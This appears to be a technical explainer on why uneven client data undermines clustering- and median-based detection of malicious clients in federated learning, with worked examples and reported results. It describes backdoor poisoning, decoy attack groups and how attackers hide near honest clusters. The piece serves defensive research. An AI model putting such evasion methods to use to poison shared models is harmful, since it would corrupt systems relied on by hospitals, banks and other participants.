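# How uneven client data defeats clustering-based detection of malicious clients in federated learning

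## Client updates, uneven data and the assumptions of outlier detectors

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the shared model on its own records, and a central server combines the results without receiving the records. McMahan and colleagues introduced the standard version, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Because the server never sees the records, it has no direct way to check a client's work. A malicious client can exploit this by sending results intended to harm the model.

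Many defenses compare the clients' updates with one another. They assume that honest clients train the same model on similar data, so honest updates should be close together and a malicious one should be far from them. The server runs a clustering algorithm, keeps the group it takes to be honest and discards the rest. But honest clients may have very different data. A hospital that specializes in skin disease and one that specializes in heart disease may both be honest and still send very different updates. A detector may then reject an honest hospital's update, or accept an attacker's because it looks like the update of a hospital with unusual patients.

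### One round of training

A neural network is, for present purposes, a long list of numbers, its parameters. Write w for the current list. At the start of a round the server sends w to the clients, or to a random selection of them. Each client then makes several passes over its own data with stochastic gradient descent, a procedure that nudges the parameters again and again in whichever direction lowers the model's error on a small batch of examples. Client i ends up with its own version, wᵢ, and sends back the difference:

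Δᵢ = wᵢ − w

A client update is the difference between the model's parameters after a client trains it and the shared parameters the client started with. If the shared model had only three parameters, (0.20, −0.50, 1.00), and a client's training moved them to (0.25, −0.60, 1.00), the update would be (0.05, −0.10, 0). Real updates can have millions of entries, but the geometry is the same. Each update is a vector, with a direction and a length, and the server can calculate the angle between any two.

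To finish the round, the server averages the updates and adds the average to w. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) describes this loop and a simpler one, in which each client sends a single gradient (the slope of its error with respect to every parameter) instead of the difference between its trained parameters and w. Most of the mathematics below uses the simpler loop. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so an update in that loop is the gradient scaled and with its sign reversed.

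A plain average offers no protection. One client that sends a large enough vector can drag the average anywhere, whatever the others send.

Attackers have different goals. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes attacks that lower the model's overall accuracy, which usually require control of a large percentage of the clients. A crude version computes an honest update and reverses its sign. Other attackers plant a backdoor, so that the model works normally on ordinary inputs but gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contains a trigger, such as a small square stuck onto an image. The trigger can also occur naturally. *Breaking the Illusion* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of green cars that an attacker labels "frog". In the paper's default setup, a malicious client tampers with only a fifth of its examples and trains normally on the rest, which means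 that much of its update comes from normal training. Theory papers call any client that may send arbitrary vectors "Byzantine", whether the cause is malice or broken hardware.

### How client data differs, and how experiments imitate it

Data is IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client draws its examples from the same distribution, and non-IID when the distributions differ. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (Li, Diao and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark of ways data can be non-IID, most of which Ye and colleagues use. Here, x is an input, such as an image, and y is its label.

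Label skew means that clients hold the classes in different proportions, so P(y) differs between them. Examples of a given class, such as the digit 7, still come from the same distribution on every client. *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* (2022) divides a client's classes into majority classes, minority classes and missing classes, of which the client has no examples. Feature skew means that clients hold the same classes but their inputs look different because of handwriting, cameras or noise. P(x) then differs between clients, but the correct label for a given input stays the same. Quantity skew means that clients draw from the same distribution but hold different amounts of data, as when a large bank has more customers than a small one.

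Real federated datasets are scarce, and experimenters can't adjust how uneven they are. So they usually split a public dataset among simulated clients.

The crudest way to create label skew is to fix #C, the number of distinct classes each client holds. When #C = 2, the experimenter randomly assigns two labels to each client, then divides each label's examples equally among the clients that hold it. McMahan and colleagues had already split MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, so that each client held examples of two digits, and called this split "pathological".

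The smoother way to split the data, written Dir(α), uses the Dirichlet distribution, which generates lists of shares that add up to one. For each class, the experimenter draws one list, with a share for every client, and divides the examples accordingly. A large α makes the shares nearly equal, while a small α gives almost all of the class to one or two clients. In *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) give an example in which five clients receive 15, 52, 10, 20 and 3 percent of a class. They describe the unevenness as extreme for α up to 0.1 and moderate for α from about 0.3 to 1, and they treat the data as nearly IID when α is 100 or more.

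This example has five clients and five classes, numbered 0 to 4, with 1,000 examples in each class. The values in the Dir(0.1) column below are invented to show the unevenness typical of such a draw.

| Client | Holds under #C = 2 | Holds under Dir(0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 of class 0, 500 of class 1 | 612 of class 0, 778 of class 3 |
| 2 | 500 of class 0, 500 of class 1 | 641 of class 2, 17 of class 4 |
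| 3 | 500 of class 2, 500 of class 3 | 385 of class 0, 1 of class 1 |
| 4 | 500 of class 3, 500 of class 4 | 3 of class 0, 999 of class 1, 222 of class 3, 983 of class 4 |
| 5 | 500 of class 2, 500 of class 4 | 359 of class 2 |

Under #C = 2, clients 1 and 2 hold the same classes and share none with the other three. Under Dir(0.1), no two clients have the same class mix, and client 4 holds six times as much data as client 5, so this split produces some quantity skew as well as label skew.

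Two papers that report the same α may also have tested quite different conditions, because a second recipe defines α differently. In *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019), each client gets its own randomly drawn mix of classes, and as α approaches zero, every client ends up with a single class. In this recipe, α is a total split evenly over ten classes, so α = 1 corresponds to 0.1 per class.

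Experimenters can imitate feature skew by splitting the data evenly and then adding random noise that grows from client to client. Client i of N receives Gaussian noise of level σ·i/N, so the first client's data stays almost clean and the last client's gets noise of level σ. The definition of this level also differs between papers. Li, Diao and colleagues call it the variance of the noise, while Ye and colleagues call it the standard deviation. With σ = 0.1, the noisiest client's standard deviation is about 0.32 if the level is a variance and 0.1 if it is a standard deviation. FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters that records who wrote each one, is a more natural source of feature skew. Experimenters assign all of a writer's characters to the same client, so stroke width and slant vary between clients without artificial noise. If each client receives many writers, though, some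 of the difference presumably averages out.

Under quantity skew, a single Dirichlet draw over the clients sets the fraction of the dataset that each one gets, and the examples are picked at random.

These recipes make skew measurable but lose some realism. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a fixed α mainly skews the label proportions and leaves out other features of real deployments, such as clients that join and leave.

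### Why honest updates spread out or form groups

The effect of labels is easiest to see in the model's last layer, which produces one score per class. With cross-entropy, the usual loss function, the gradient is negative for the correct class's score and positive for every other score. *iDLG* (2020) derives this rule and uses it to recover private labels from shared gradients. Since training moves against the gradient, each example raises its own class's score and lowers the others.

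Suppose there are four classes, A to D, and an untrained model that gives each a probability of ¼. The push on a class's score is that class's share of the client's data minus the model's predicted probability. A client whose data is half A and half B therefore pushes the four scores by (+¼, +¼, −¼, −¼). A client with half C and half D pushes them by (−¼, −¼, +¼, +¼), and one with half A and half C by (+¼, −¼, +¼, −¼).

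Detectors often compare such vectors by cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The A-and-B client's update has similarity 1 with the update of another A-and-B client, 0 with that of the A-and-C client and −1 with that of the C-and-D client, even though all of these clients are honest.

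Other layers and later rounds blur the picture, but the principle is general. Bao and He (2022), in *BOBA*, show that under label skew the expected gradient of an honest client is a weighted mix:

E[gᵢ] = pᵢ₁γ₁ + pᵢ₂γ₂ + … + pᵢ꜀γ꜀

Here c is the number of classes, γ₁ is the expected gradient that examples of class 1 alone would produce, and pᵢ₁ is the share of class 1 in client i's data. For three classes, the possible mixes fill a triangle, with single-class clients at the corners and balanced clients in the middle. Honest updates scatter across the triangle if every client has its own mix, but gather around a few points if a few mixes recur, as with two kinds of specialist hospital. An honest subpopulation is a group of honest clients whose similar data gives them similar updates, and an honest minority is any such group smaller than the largest one.

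In *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) proved a bound on the distance between the weights learned by federated training and those learned by training on pooled data. The bound grows with the skew in a client's data, which they measure as the sum, over all classes, of the absolute differences between the client's class shares and the population's. With ten equally common classes, this sum is 0 for a client with equal amounts of all ten, 1.4 for a client with equal amounts of three, 1.6 for two and 1.8 for a single class.

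More training does not necessarily close the gap. *Clustered Federated Learning* (Sattler, Müller and Samek, 2019) considers two honest groups with different data distributions. When the shared model converges, the weighted sum of the two groups' gradients, a₁G₁ + a₂G₂, is zero, where a₁ and a₂ are the groups' shares of the data. Either both gradients are zero, because one model suits both groups, or G₁ = −(a₂/a₁)G₂, so the gradients point in opposite directions. In the second case, without sampling noise, the cosine similarity between clients' gradients is 1 within each group and −1 between the groups.

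Sattler and colleagues group clients by the cosine similarity of their updates in order to train a separate model for each group. They also mention adversaries as a special case of clients whose data a shared model cannot fit along with everyone else's. The same calculation therefore finds both honest and malicious groups, and a detector cannot tell them apart from the similarity value alone.

Feature skew also makes client updates differ, because the gradient for a last-layer weight is the error on a class multiplied by the features that the rest of the network extracted from the input. Two clients with identical labels but different handwriting have different features, and so different gradients. *FedFA* (2022) concludes that label skew and feature skew both make classifier updates diverge. Quantity skew mostly changes the length of updates. A client with more data takes more training steps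 in the same number of passes over its data, so its update tends to be longer, as Li, Diao and colleagues note. When a client has very few examples, the direction of its update also depends more on chance.

### The detection pipeline

Ye and colleagues, who compared nine defenses, break detection into three steps: measure each update, amplify the differences, and decide whom to exclude.

The simplest approach is to measure the whole update. Some detectors use only the last layer, on the grounds that a backdoor attacker's false labels affect it most. By the reasoning above, label skew among honest clients also affects that layer strongly. Other detectors convert the update into frequencies, much as image compression does, or test whether it fits the client's update from the previous round. Some run each client's model on clean examples and record the activations of its internal units.

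To amplify the differences between clients, a detector can represent each client by a list of its distances to every other client. It can also measure each client's distance to a reference. The reference may be an update the server trains on its own small, clean dataset, but this works badly if honest clients' data looks different from the server's. It may also be the median of all updates, which is reliable only if most clients are honest. Another technique treats closeness between clients as suspicious, because malicious clients share a goal and may resemble one another more than honest clients do. A detector can also add up evidence over several rounds.

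A detector may exclude clients by a fixed rule, such as removing a set number of the most suspicious clients or everyone beyond a set distance. It may instead use a clustering algorithm to decide which clients to exclude, and four such algorithms come up repeatedly.

K-means starts with k provisional centers, where k is the number of clusters the detector looks for. It assigns every update to the nearest center, moves each center to the mean of its members and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Every update ends up in one of the k clusters, even if the updates naturally form more or fewer than k groups.

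Agglomerative clustering starts with each update in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until a chosen number remain or the closest two are farther apart than a chosen distance.

DBSCAN finds clusters in dense regions of updates. The user sets a radius and a minimum number of neighbors. Updates with at least that many neighbors within the radius form the core of a cluster, and updates farther than the radius from every core update count as noise. DBSCAN determines the number of clusters from the data, but it applies the same radius to tight and loose groups.

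HDBSCAN in effect tries all radii instead of fixing one, and keeps the clusters that persist over a long range of them. This lets it find clusters of different densities. The user still sets a minimum cluster size, and the algorithm still labels updates that fit no cluster as noise.

### Three assumptions

A clustering algorithm groups client updates but doesn't label the groups. Detectors therefore add assumptions to decide which clients are malicious. Sources often treat these assumptions as one, though they can fail separately.

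The single-cluster assumption is that all honest updates form one dense cluster. *GShield* (2025), for example, groups updates by cosine similarity and presumes that the dominant, high-density cluster is benign. According to the paper, the method needs no assumptions about how client data is distributed. That is hard to reconcile with this presumption, because whether honest clients form one dominant cluster depends on how their data is distributed.

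The fixed-count assumption is that the right number of clusters is known in advance, usually two, one honest and one malicious. With two honest subpopulations and one group of attackers, the right number is three, and a detector with k = 2 has to merge two of the groups or split members of the same group between clusters. *FedClust* (Islam, Javaherian and colleagues, 2024), which clusters honest clients to train better models for them, points out that the number is very hard to determine without knowing the clients' data distributions. In federated learning, the server lacks that knowledge by design.

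The honest-majority assumption is that more than half the clients are honest. *SRFed* (2026), which separates client models with k-means, requires most clients to be benign for its guarantee on non-IID data. Even when this condition holds for the whole population, it can fail in a single round. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks 25 at random each round, malicious clients will outnumber honest ones in about one round in 150. Li, Ngai and Voigt avoid the problem by having every client take part in every round, which real systems with millions of phones cannot do.

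Detectors often assume that if most clients are honest, the largest cluster must be honest too. FLAME goes further and requires the honest cluster to hold more than half the clients. Neither condition follows from an honest majority. Suppose 70 of 100 clients are honest but belong to subpopulations of 25, 24 and 21 that form separate clusters, while the 30 malicious clients send nearly identical updates. The malicious cluster is then the largest, and a detector that keeps only that cluster will admit every attacker and exclude every honest client.

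The rule can discard honest clients even when it picks an honest cluster. If the 70 honest clients split into groups of 40 and 30, the detector keeps the 40 and discards the 30 along with the attackers.

### Measuring success

Four measures recur in the experiments. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of malicious clients that the detector flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of honest clients that it keeps. In the case just described, suppose that three of the 30 attackers also slip into the cluster that the detector keeps:

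| | Flagged | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients (30) | 27 | 3 |
| Honest clients (70) | 30 | 40 |

The TPR is 27/30, or 90%, and the TNR is 40/70, or 57%. Neither rate means much alone, since a detector that flags every client has a TPR of 100%. Ye and colleagues average both rates over all rounds, so a TPR of 90% might mean that a tenth of the attackers go undetected in every round, or that all of them go undetected in one round out of ten.

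The other two measures concern the finished model. Backdoor accuracy is the share of trigger inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer, so a defender wants it low. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. It falls only slightly when a detector excludes an honest minority. For example, with ten equally common classes, a model that never recognizes one of them can still score 90%.

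## Detectors that always split clients into two groups

Auror, one of the earliest detectors of malicious clients, sorts all clients into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspicious. Shen, Tople and Saxena introduced it in *AUROR* (2016) for a method closely related to federated averaging, in which users send noisy gradients to a server. Later detectors measure clients differently, and some first check whether to split the clients at all. But some designs published in 2026 still divide clients into two groups, and this fails in a predictable way when honest clients form more than one group.

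### How Auror works

Auror doesn't cluster whole updates. It examines one parameter of the model at a time, over the first ten passes of training:

1. For each parameter, the server collects the gradient value that every user sent and splits these numbers with k-means, using k = 2.
2. It measures the distance between the two cluster centers. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the parameter counts as "indicative" of an attack. The threshold was 0.02 for MNIST and 0.0045 for a set of German traffic signs.
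3. For each indicative parameter, it marks any cluster that holds fewer than half the users as suspicious.
4. It classifies a user as malicious if the user falls into suspicious clusters for more than half of the indicative parameters. The server then retrains the model without these users.

Because of the threshold in step 2, Auror flags no clients if no parameter shows a large enough gap. However, Shen and colleagues note that the right threshold depends on how the training data is distributed, and the server can't see that data. The server also can't tell from a large gap what caused it.

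The tests of Auror avoided this problem because they divided 60,000 MNIST images evenly among 30 users. Each malicious user filled its share with copies of one digit labeled as another, such as 7s labeled "8". Auror found every malicious user when 10 to 30 percent of users were malicious, and the attack then succeeded on fewer than 5 percent of the targeted images. In the 7-as-8 attack with 30 percent malicious users, two honest users fell into suspicious clusters for three of the 64 indicative parameters, far below the threshold of half for flagging a user as malicious.

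Label skew can eliminate that margin because all 64 parameters were in the last layer, where skew among honest clients also has a strong effect. In an untrained model that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, an attacker whose images are all labeled 8 pushes the score for 8 by +0.9 and every other score by −0.1, and so does an honest client who holds only 8s. The two clients therefore send identical gradients for the last-layer biases, the constants added to each class's score. Their gradients for the last-layer weights still differ, because the attacker's 7s produce different features from real 8s, but both clients can differ from the majority in the same direction.

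### Auror against a stealthier attack

*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) tests a reimplementation of Auror against a backdoor attack called constrain-and-scale. The attacker trains the backdoor while keeping its model close to the honest ones, and adjusts the size of its update to increase the backdoor's effect. The figures below are percentages.

| Dataset | Backdoor accuracy, no defense | Backdoor accuracy, Auror | Main-task accuracy, no defense | Main-task accuracy, Auror |
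|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit (word prediction) | 100 | 100 | 22.6 | 22.5 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 81.9 | 100 | 89.8 | 26.1 |
| IoT-Traffic (intrusion detection) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96.6 |

On CIFAR-10, Auror was worse than no defense on both measures. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues explain that some defenses remove many honest updates and too few malicious ones, which increases the attackers' share of the average. Auror's true positive rate was 0% on all three datasets. They calculate this rate differently, as the share of flagged clients that are malicious, but a zero still means that Auror caught no attackers.

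Uneven data does not explain the 26.1%, because each CIFAR-10 client received a random set of images, which made the data close to IID. The Reddit data was naturally uneven, since each client was a different Reddit user, and Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues attribute Auror's failure there to non-IID data. But Auror also missed every attacker on CIFAR-10, so the stealth of the attack could explain both results. A small calculation isolates the effect of an honest minority better than this comparison does.

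### Twenty clients on a line

Suppose the server reduces each update to a single number. Twelve honest clients are at 0, five honest clients with unusual data are at 10, and three malicious clients are at 3. K-means with k = 2 looks for the split with the smallest squared error, which is the sum of the squared distances between each update and the center of its cluster. There are three ways to divide the clients without breaking up a group:

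| One cluster | Other cluster | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 honest at 0, 3 malicious at 3 | 5 honest at 10 | 21.6 |
| 12 honest at 0 | 3 malicious at 3, 5 honest at 10 | 91.9 |
| 12 honest at 0, 5 honest at 10 | 3 malicious at 3 | 352.9 |

In the chosen split, the first cluster has its center at 0.6, so its squared error is 12 × 0.6² + 3 × 2.4² = 21.6, and the second cluster has zero error. A detector that discards the smaller cluster removes five honest clients and keeps every attacker. Its TPR is 0% and its TNR is 12/17, or 71%. The attackers' share of the average rises from 15% to 20%.

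The correct split has the largest error of the three. Putting a group of n updates in the same cluster as a group of m updates, at a distance d, adds this much squared error:

nm/(n + m) × d²

Merging a small group with a nearby one adds little to the clustering error. Attackers can exploit this by keeping their group small and close to the majority, but an honest minority can't choose its data.

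If the attackers move further out, past about 4.7, k-means groups them with the five honest clients at 10, and the detector discards all eight. It catches the attackers, but its TNR is still 71%. K-means isolates the attackers only if they are above about 23.7 or below about −12.1, which is further from the majority than the honest minority is. Anywhere between those two values, the detector discards the five honest clients.

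### Why a third cluster is not enough

With k = 3, k-means finds the three groups exactly, with a squared error of zero. The server still has to decide which groups to discard. Discarding the smallest group works here because that group is the three attackers.

Now suppose there are five attackers and the honest minority has only three clients. The twelve majority clients stay where they are. K-means again finds all three groups, but the rule now removes the three honest minority clients and keeps the five attackers, who make up a quarter of all clients.

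Changing the rule can't fix this. Suppose the server sees twelve updates at 0, five at 10 and three at 3. The five could be an honest minority and the three attackers, or the other way round. The server receives the same numbers either way, so any rule that relies only on those numbers makes the same decision, which is wrong in at least one of the two cases. Auror's rule of marking every cluster with fewer than half the users would remove both small groups. That removes the attackers but also excludes every honest minority.

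### More groups than clusters

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues use the pigeonhole principle to make a more general argument against fixing the number of clusters. Suppose an attacker plants several backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and its own group of malicious clients. If there are *a* malicious groups, the honest clients bring the total to *a* + 1. When *a* is at least *k*, the detector's fixed number of clusters, clients from at least two groups must share a cluster.

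The principle guarantees that two groups share a cluster, but not which two. If both are malicious, the merger does no harm, so the argument shows only that the attacker can *likely* get a backdoored update into the honest cluster. An attacker can improve the odds with decoys. In an example from the FLAME paper, one group of malicious clients plants a backdoor while another sends random models. The random models are so unusual that k-means with k = 2 puts them in their own cluster and groups the backdoored updates with the honest ones.

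This argument counts all honest clients as one group. If they form h subpopulations instead, there are h + a groups in total, and the attacker needs only

a = k − h + 1

attack groups to force a merger. With k = 2, that means two attack groups if the honest clients are all alike, but only one if they form two subpopulations. With k = 5 and four honest subpopulations, it means two attack groups instead of five. In the example with twenty clients, the five honest clients at 10 did the work of the decoys, and the attacker didn't have to spend any clients on it.

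A server that chooses a large k to be safe may set it higher than the number of natural groups. K-means then splits a natural group, and some of the honest majority can end up in a small cluster that looks suspicious. FLAME avoids a fixed k by using HDBSCAN.

### FLDetector: scoring how predictable a client is

*FLDetector* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) scores how predictable each client is from round to round and checks for more than one cluster before splitting the clients.

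When the shared model changes a little, an honest client's gradient should change in a way that depends on the shape of its loss function. For client i in round t:

gᵢ(t) = gᵢ(t−1) + Hᵢ × (w(t) − w(t−1))

Here Hᵢ is the client's Hessian, the matrix that describes how its gradient responds to changes in the parameters, averaged over the path from the old model to the new one. The server can't compute Hᵢ without the client's data, so it estimates a single matrix, Ĥ, from recent changes in the shared model and in the combined update, and uses it to predict every client's next gradient. It computes Ĥ with L-BFGS, a standard method for approximating curvature from past steps.

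The server then measures the distance between each client's predicted and actual gradients and divides it by the sum of all clients' distances. A client's suspicion score is the average of this figure over the last ten rounds. Malicious clients should have high scores because they make up their updates instead of computing them from a fixed dataset.

For an honest client, subtracting the actual gradient from the prediction leaves

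(Ĥ − Hᵢ) × (w(t) − w(t−1))

The gradient itself cancels out of the score, which is why the method copes with mild skew. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and the gradient is w for the honest majority and w − 10 for the honest minority. A detector that compares the gradients directly finds two groups 10 apart. But when w increases by 0.1, both gradients increase by 0.1. If the server correctly estimates the curvature as 1, it predicts both groups' gradients exactly, and both groups score zero.

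Stronger skew can change the curvature too. If the minority's gradient is 2(w − 10), its curvature is 2, while the majority's is still 1. With 70 majority clients and 30 minority clients, the average curvature is 1.3. If the server estimates that average correctly and w increases by 0.1, the prediction error is 0.03 for each majority client and 0.07 for each minority client. The minority looks more than twice as suspicious only because the larger group has more influence on the estimate.

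A crude attacker would still stand out. Suppose a malicious client with the majority's data reverses the sign of its gradient, and the server's estimate stays at 1.3. The server predicts an increase of 0.13 and receives a decrease of 0.1, an error of 0.23. The two honest groups' errors are similar by comparison. The honest minority is most at risk when nobody attacks, or when the attackers are subtle enough to have low scores.

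### The gap statistic

To decide whether the scores form more than one cluster, FLDetector uses the gap statistic, a general method for estimating the number of clusters in a dataset. The server rescales the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. It runs k-means for every k from 1 to 10 and records the squared error, V(k). It also generates B artificial datasets (20 by default), each with as many points as there are clients, spread uniformly between 0 and 1. Running k-means on the b-th of these gives the error V*(k, b). Then:

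Gap(k) = (1/B) × [log V*(k, 1) + … + log V*(k, B)] − log V(k)

The gap is large when the real scores are much more tightly clustered than uniform points would be. The server picks the smallest k for which

Gap(k) ≥ Gap(k+1) − s(k+1)

where s(k+1) is the standard deviation of log V*(k+1, b) over the artificial datasets, multiplied by √(1 + 1/B). This margin keeps sampling noise from adding clusters.

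Cutting a uniform spread of points in half reduces the squared error to about a quarter. As a rule of thumb, the gap statistic therefore indicates more than one cluster when a split reduces the squared error of the real scores by clearly more than a factor of four. The best split of a single bell-shaped group reduces the error by a factor of only about 2.75, so the server excludes no clients.

Two honest groups can exceed the factor of four. For groups of 70 and 30 clients, this happens when their average scores are more than roughly 3.8 within-group standard deviations apart. In the example with errors of 0.03 and 0.07, a standard deviation below about 0.01 within each group would be enough. Even a small absolute difference can exceed the factor, because the server rescales the scores before it runs the test.

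If the gap statistic indicates more than one cluster, FLDetector runs k-means again with k = 2, even if the statistic indicated three or more. It classifies the cluster with the higher average score as malicious, removes its members and restarts training. In the example, it would remove all 30 minority clients. Detection then ends, so an attacker who had behaved honestly until then would not be checked again.

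Zhang and colleagues do not analyze this situation. They prove that honest clients have lower expected scores than malicious ones, but the proof assumes IID data, plain averaging, a small enough learning rate and attackers who reverse their gradients. Their experiments include uneven data. In one, each of 300 clients held the handwriting of a different FEMNIST writer, and 84 clients were malicious. FLDetector caught every malicious client under all four attacks and all four ways of combining updates that they tried, and kept 80 to 100 percent of the honest clients.

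This result is due mostly to the scores. Zhang and colleagues tested a version that kept the same clustering step but scored clients by the length of their updates. With plain averaging and an attack that keeps malicious updates within a limited range, it flagged 93 percent of the honest clients and none of the attackers.

Differences in handwriting are a fairly mild form of skew, though. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that detection accuracy began to fall once label skew passed a level that differed between attacks. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that FLDetector missed malicious clients in many cases, and attributes this to non-IID data.

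### Two groups in 2026

Some recent designs still split clients in two without any check. Kamiguchi and Nishio (2026), in *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation*, train a model to recognize malware traffic from household and industrial devices. Each client is a gateway that records traffic from the devices connected to it. Some gateways are connected to infected devices and so train on contaminated data, although their owners need not be attackers.

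After a warm-up period, the server fits a two-component Gaussian mixture to the clients in every round. This method assumes that the data comes from two bell-shaped groups, and it alternates between estimating each client's probability of belonging to each group and re-estimating the groups. Unlike k-means, it can fit groups with different spreads, but the number of groups is still fixed in advance. The server then drops the group further from the shared model, without testing whether a single group would describe the clients better.

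The filter relies on only a small minority of gateways being compromised. Under that condition it worked well. In a representative test on the ToN_IoT dataset, the trained model reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed detections and false alarms) of 0.969, only 0.004 below a model trained without contamination. But that score measures how well the model recognizes malware traffic, and it can be high even if the filter removes some honest gateways.

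If most gateways are in homes, one in a factory could easily fall into the distant group. Its exclusion could also reinforce itself. Kamiguchi and Nishio expect compromised clients to drift further from the shared model over successive rounds, because the majority determines how the model changes. The same should happen to an honest minority. Once the server stops using the factory's updates, the model no longer learns from the factory's traffic, so the factory will look even more unusual in the next round.

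*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that checks each client's update by measuring its cosine similarity to the average of all updates. It excludes clients below a threshold, which can be the mean similarity. To guard against a dishonest server, the scheme also makes the server publish cryptographic proofs that it filtered and averaged the updates as promised.

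A threshold at the mean excludes at least one client in almost every round. If four honest clients have similarities of 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96, the mean is 0.93 and the threshold excludes the first two. Lesaignoux and colleagues acknowledge that the basic method always produces two clusters and could exclude up to half of the honest clients when no client is malicious. They therefore add a test of whether the split is necessary. If it isn't, the server keeps all clients in a single cluster.

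Such a test, like the gap statistic in FLDetector, addresses the shape of the data. It can prevent a pointless split when all clients are honest and similar. It can't show why two groups exist, or whether a single group is honest:

| Who the clients are | Likely test result | What the server does |
|---|---|---|
| One honest group | One cluster | Keeps everyone, correctly |
| One honest group and distinct attackers | Two clusters | Discards the attackers, if it picks the right cluster |
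| One honest group and attackers who imitate it | One cluster | Keeps the attackers |
| Two distinct honest groups | Two clusters | Discards an honest group |
| Two distinct honest groups and attackers close to one of them | Two clusters | Discards an honest group and may keep the attackers |

The proofs don't help with the last two cases, because they show only that the server followed the rule. An honest client that was excluded wouldn't find out, because Lesaignoux and colleagues hide from the clients which updates the server rejected, and how many, so that attackers can't adjust their updates to the threshold.

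## Honest clients ignored without an attack, and attackers who copy them

Some defenses combine the updates with a rule that a few extreme values can't move far, so the server never has to sort clients into groups or decide who is malicious. These rules can still shut out an honest minority as completely as a two-cluster detector does, even when no client is malicious.

### Rules that look for a typical client

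Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, tested three widely used aggregation rules. Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to its n − q − 2 nearest neighbors, where n is the number of clients and q is the number the server expects to be malicious. It then uses only the update with the lowest score as the round's result. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each parameter separately. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

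Like clustering-based detectors, these rules assume that one of the updates is typical enough to represent the rest, although they don't cluster anything themselves. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) points out that Krum depends heavily on what amounts to the single-cluster assumption.

Karimireddy and colleagues show what happens without a typical client in a small example, where each worker (their term for a client) holds either −1 or +1. Take eleven honest workers, six at −1 and five at +1. The mean is −1/11, or about −0.09. With no malicious workers expected, Krum counts nine neighbors:

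| Worker at | Neighbors at the same value | Neighbors at the other value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5, at squared distance 0 | 4, at squared distance 4 | 16 |
| +1 | 4, at squared distance 0 | 5, at squared distance 4 | 20 |

Krum therefore returns −1. The median is the sixth of the eleven sorted values, which is also −1, and on a line the geometric median equals the ordinary median. All three rules return the same result they would return without the five workers at +1. If one worker moved from −1 to +1, all three would jump to +1, while the mean would only move to +0.09.

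### Most of the digits go missing

The corresponding experiment also has no attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues removed images from MNIST so that each digit had about half as many examples as the one before, which made the most common digit 500 times as frequent as the rarest. They sorted the remaining images by digit and split the sorted list equally among 20 workers (the paper's appendix lists 24). The figures are test accuracies in percent.

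| Rule | IID data | Data split by digit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.79 | 98.75 |
| Krum | 97.95 | 89.90 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72 | 80.36 |
| Geometric median | 98.62 | 82.60 |

According to Karimireddy and colleagues, the scores below 90% correspond to a model that has learned only the two or three most common digits. The digit frequencies are consistent with this, since the most common digit makes up half of the data, the top two 75% and the top three 87.5%. The test set had the same imbalance, so a model could miss seven of the ten digits and still score almost 88%. On a test set with equal numbers of each digit, the same model would score about 30%.

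The split explains which digits disappear. About ten of the 20 workers hold only the most common digit and about five hold only the second, while a single worker holds every example of the five rarest. The model adds a constant to each digit's score. If it gives one of the rare digits a probability of p, the 19 workers without that digit each push its constant down by p, and only one worker pushes it up. The median push is −p, so the constant keeps falling until the model never predicts the digit. Under plain averaging, the push is the digit's share of the data minus p, so the constant stops falling when p matches that share. This calculation leaves out the weights, which also depend on the images and presumably helped the second and third digits survive.

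These rules also do badly when all workers draw from the same data but compute each gradient from one example. Larger batches, meaning more examples per gradient, fix that problem by averaging out the noise. They don't help when the data is split by digit, because a larger batch gives a worker a more accurate gradient for its own digits, which is no closer to anyone else's. The rules fail in the example with eleven workers even though it has no noise.

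Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that even a rule that chooses an honest worker in every round must choose the honest workers about equally often, or the model will learn from some of them and not others.

### Does clustering fail without attackers too?

Li, Ngai and Voigt ran a similar test on a clustering rule. The server calculates the cosine distance between every pair of updates, splits the updates into two groups by agglomerative clustering, and averages the larger group. They compared this rule with others on 20 clients with data split by Dir(0.1). These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies without attackers, in percent. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so 10% is no better than guessing.

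| Rule | One gradient per round, IID | One gradient per round, non-IID | Federated averaging, IID | Federated averaging, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 82.35 | 81.15 | 80.19 | 63.35 |
| Larger of two clusters | 81.80 | 79.37 | 80.15 | 61.45 |
| Krum | 67.47 | 10.00 | 72.04 | 27.09 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 78.78 | 10.00 | 80.74 | 57.62 |
| Geometric median | 63.25 | 17.09 | 72.93 | 27.95 |

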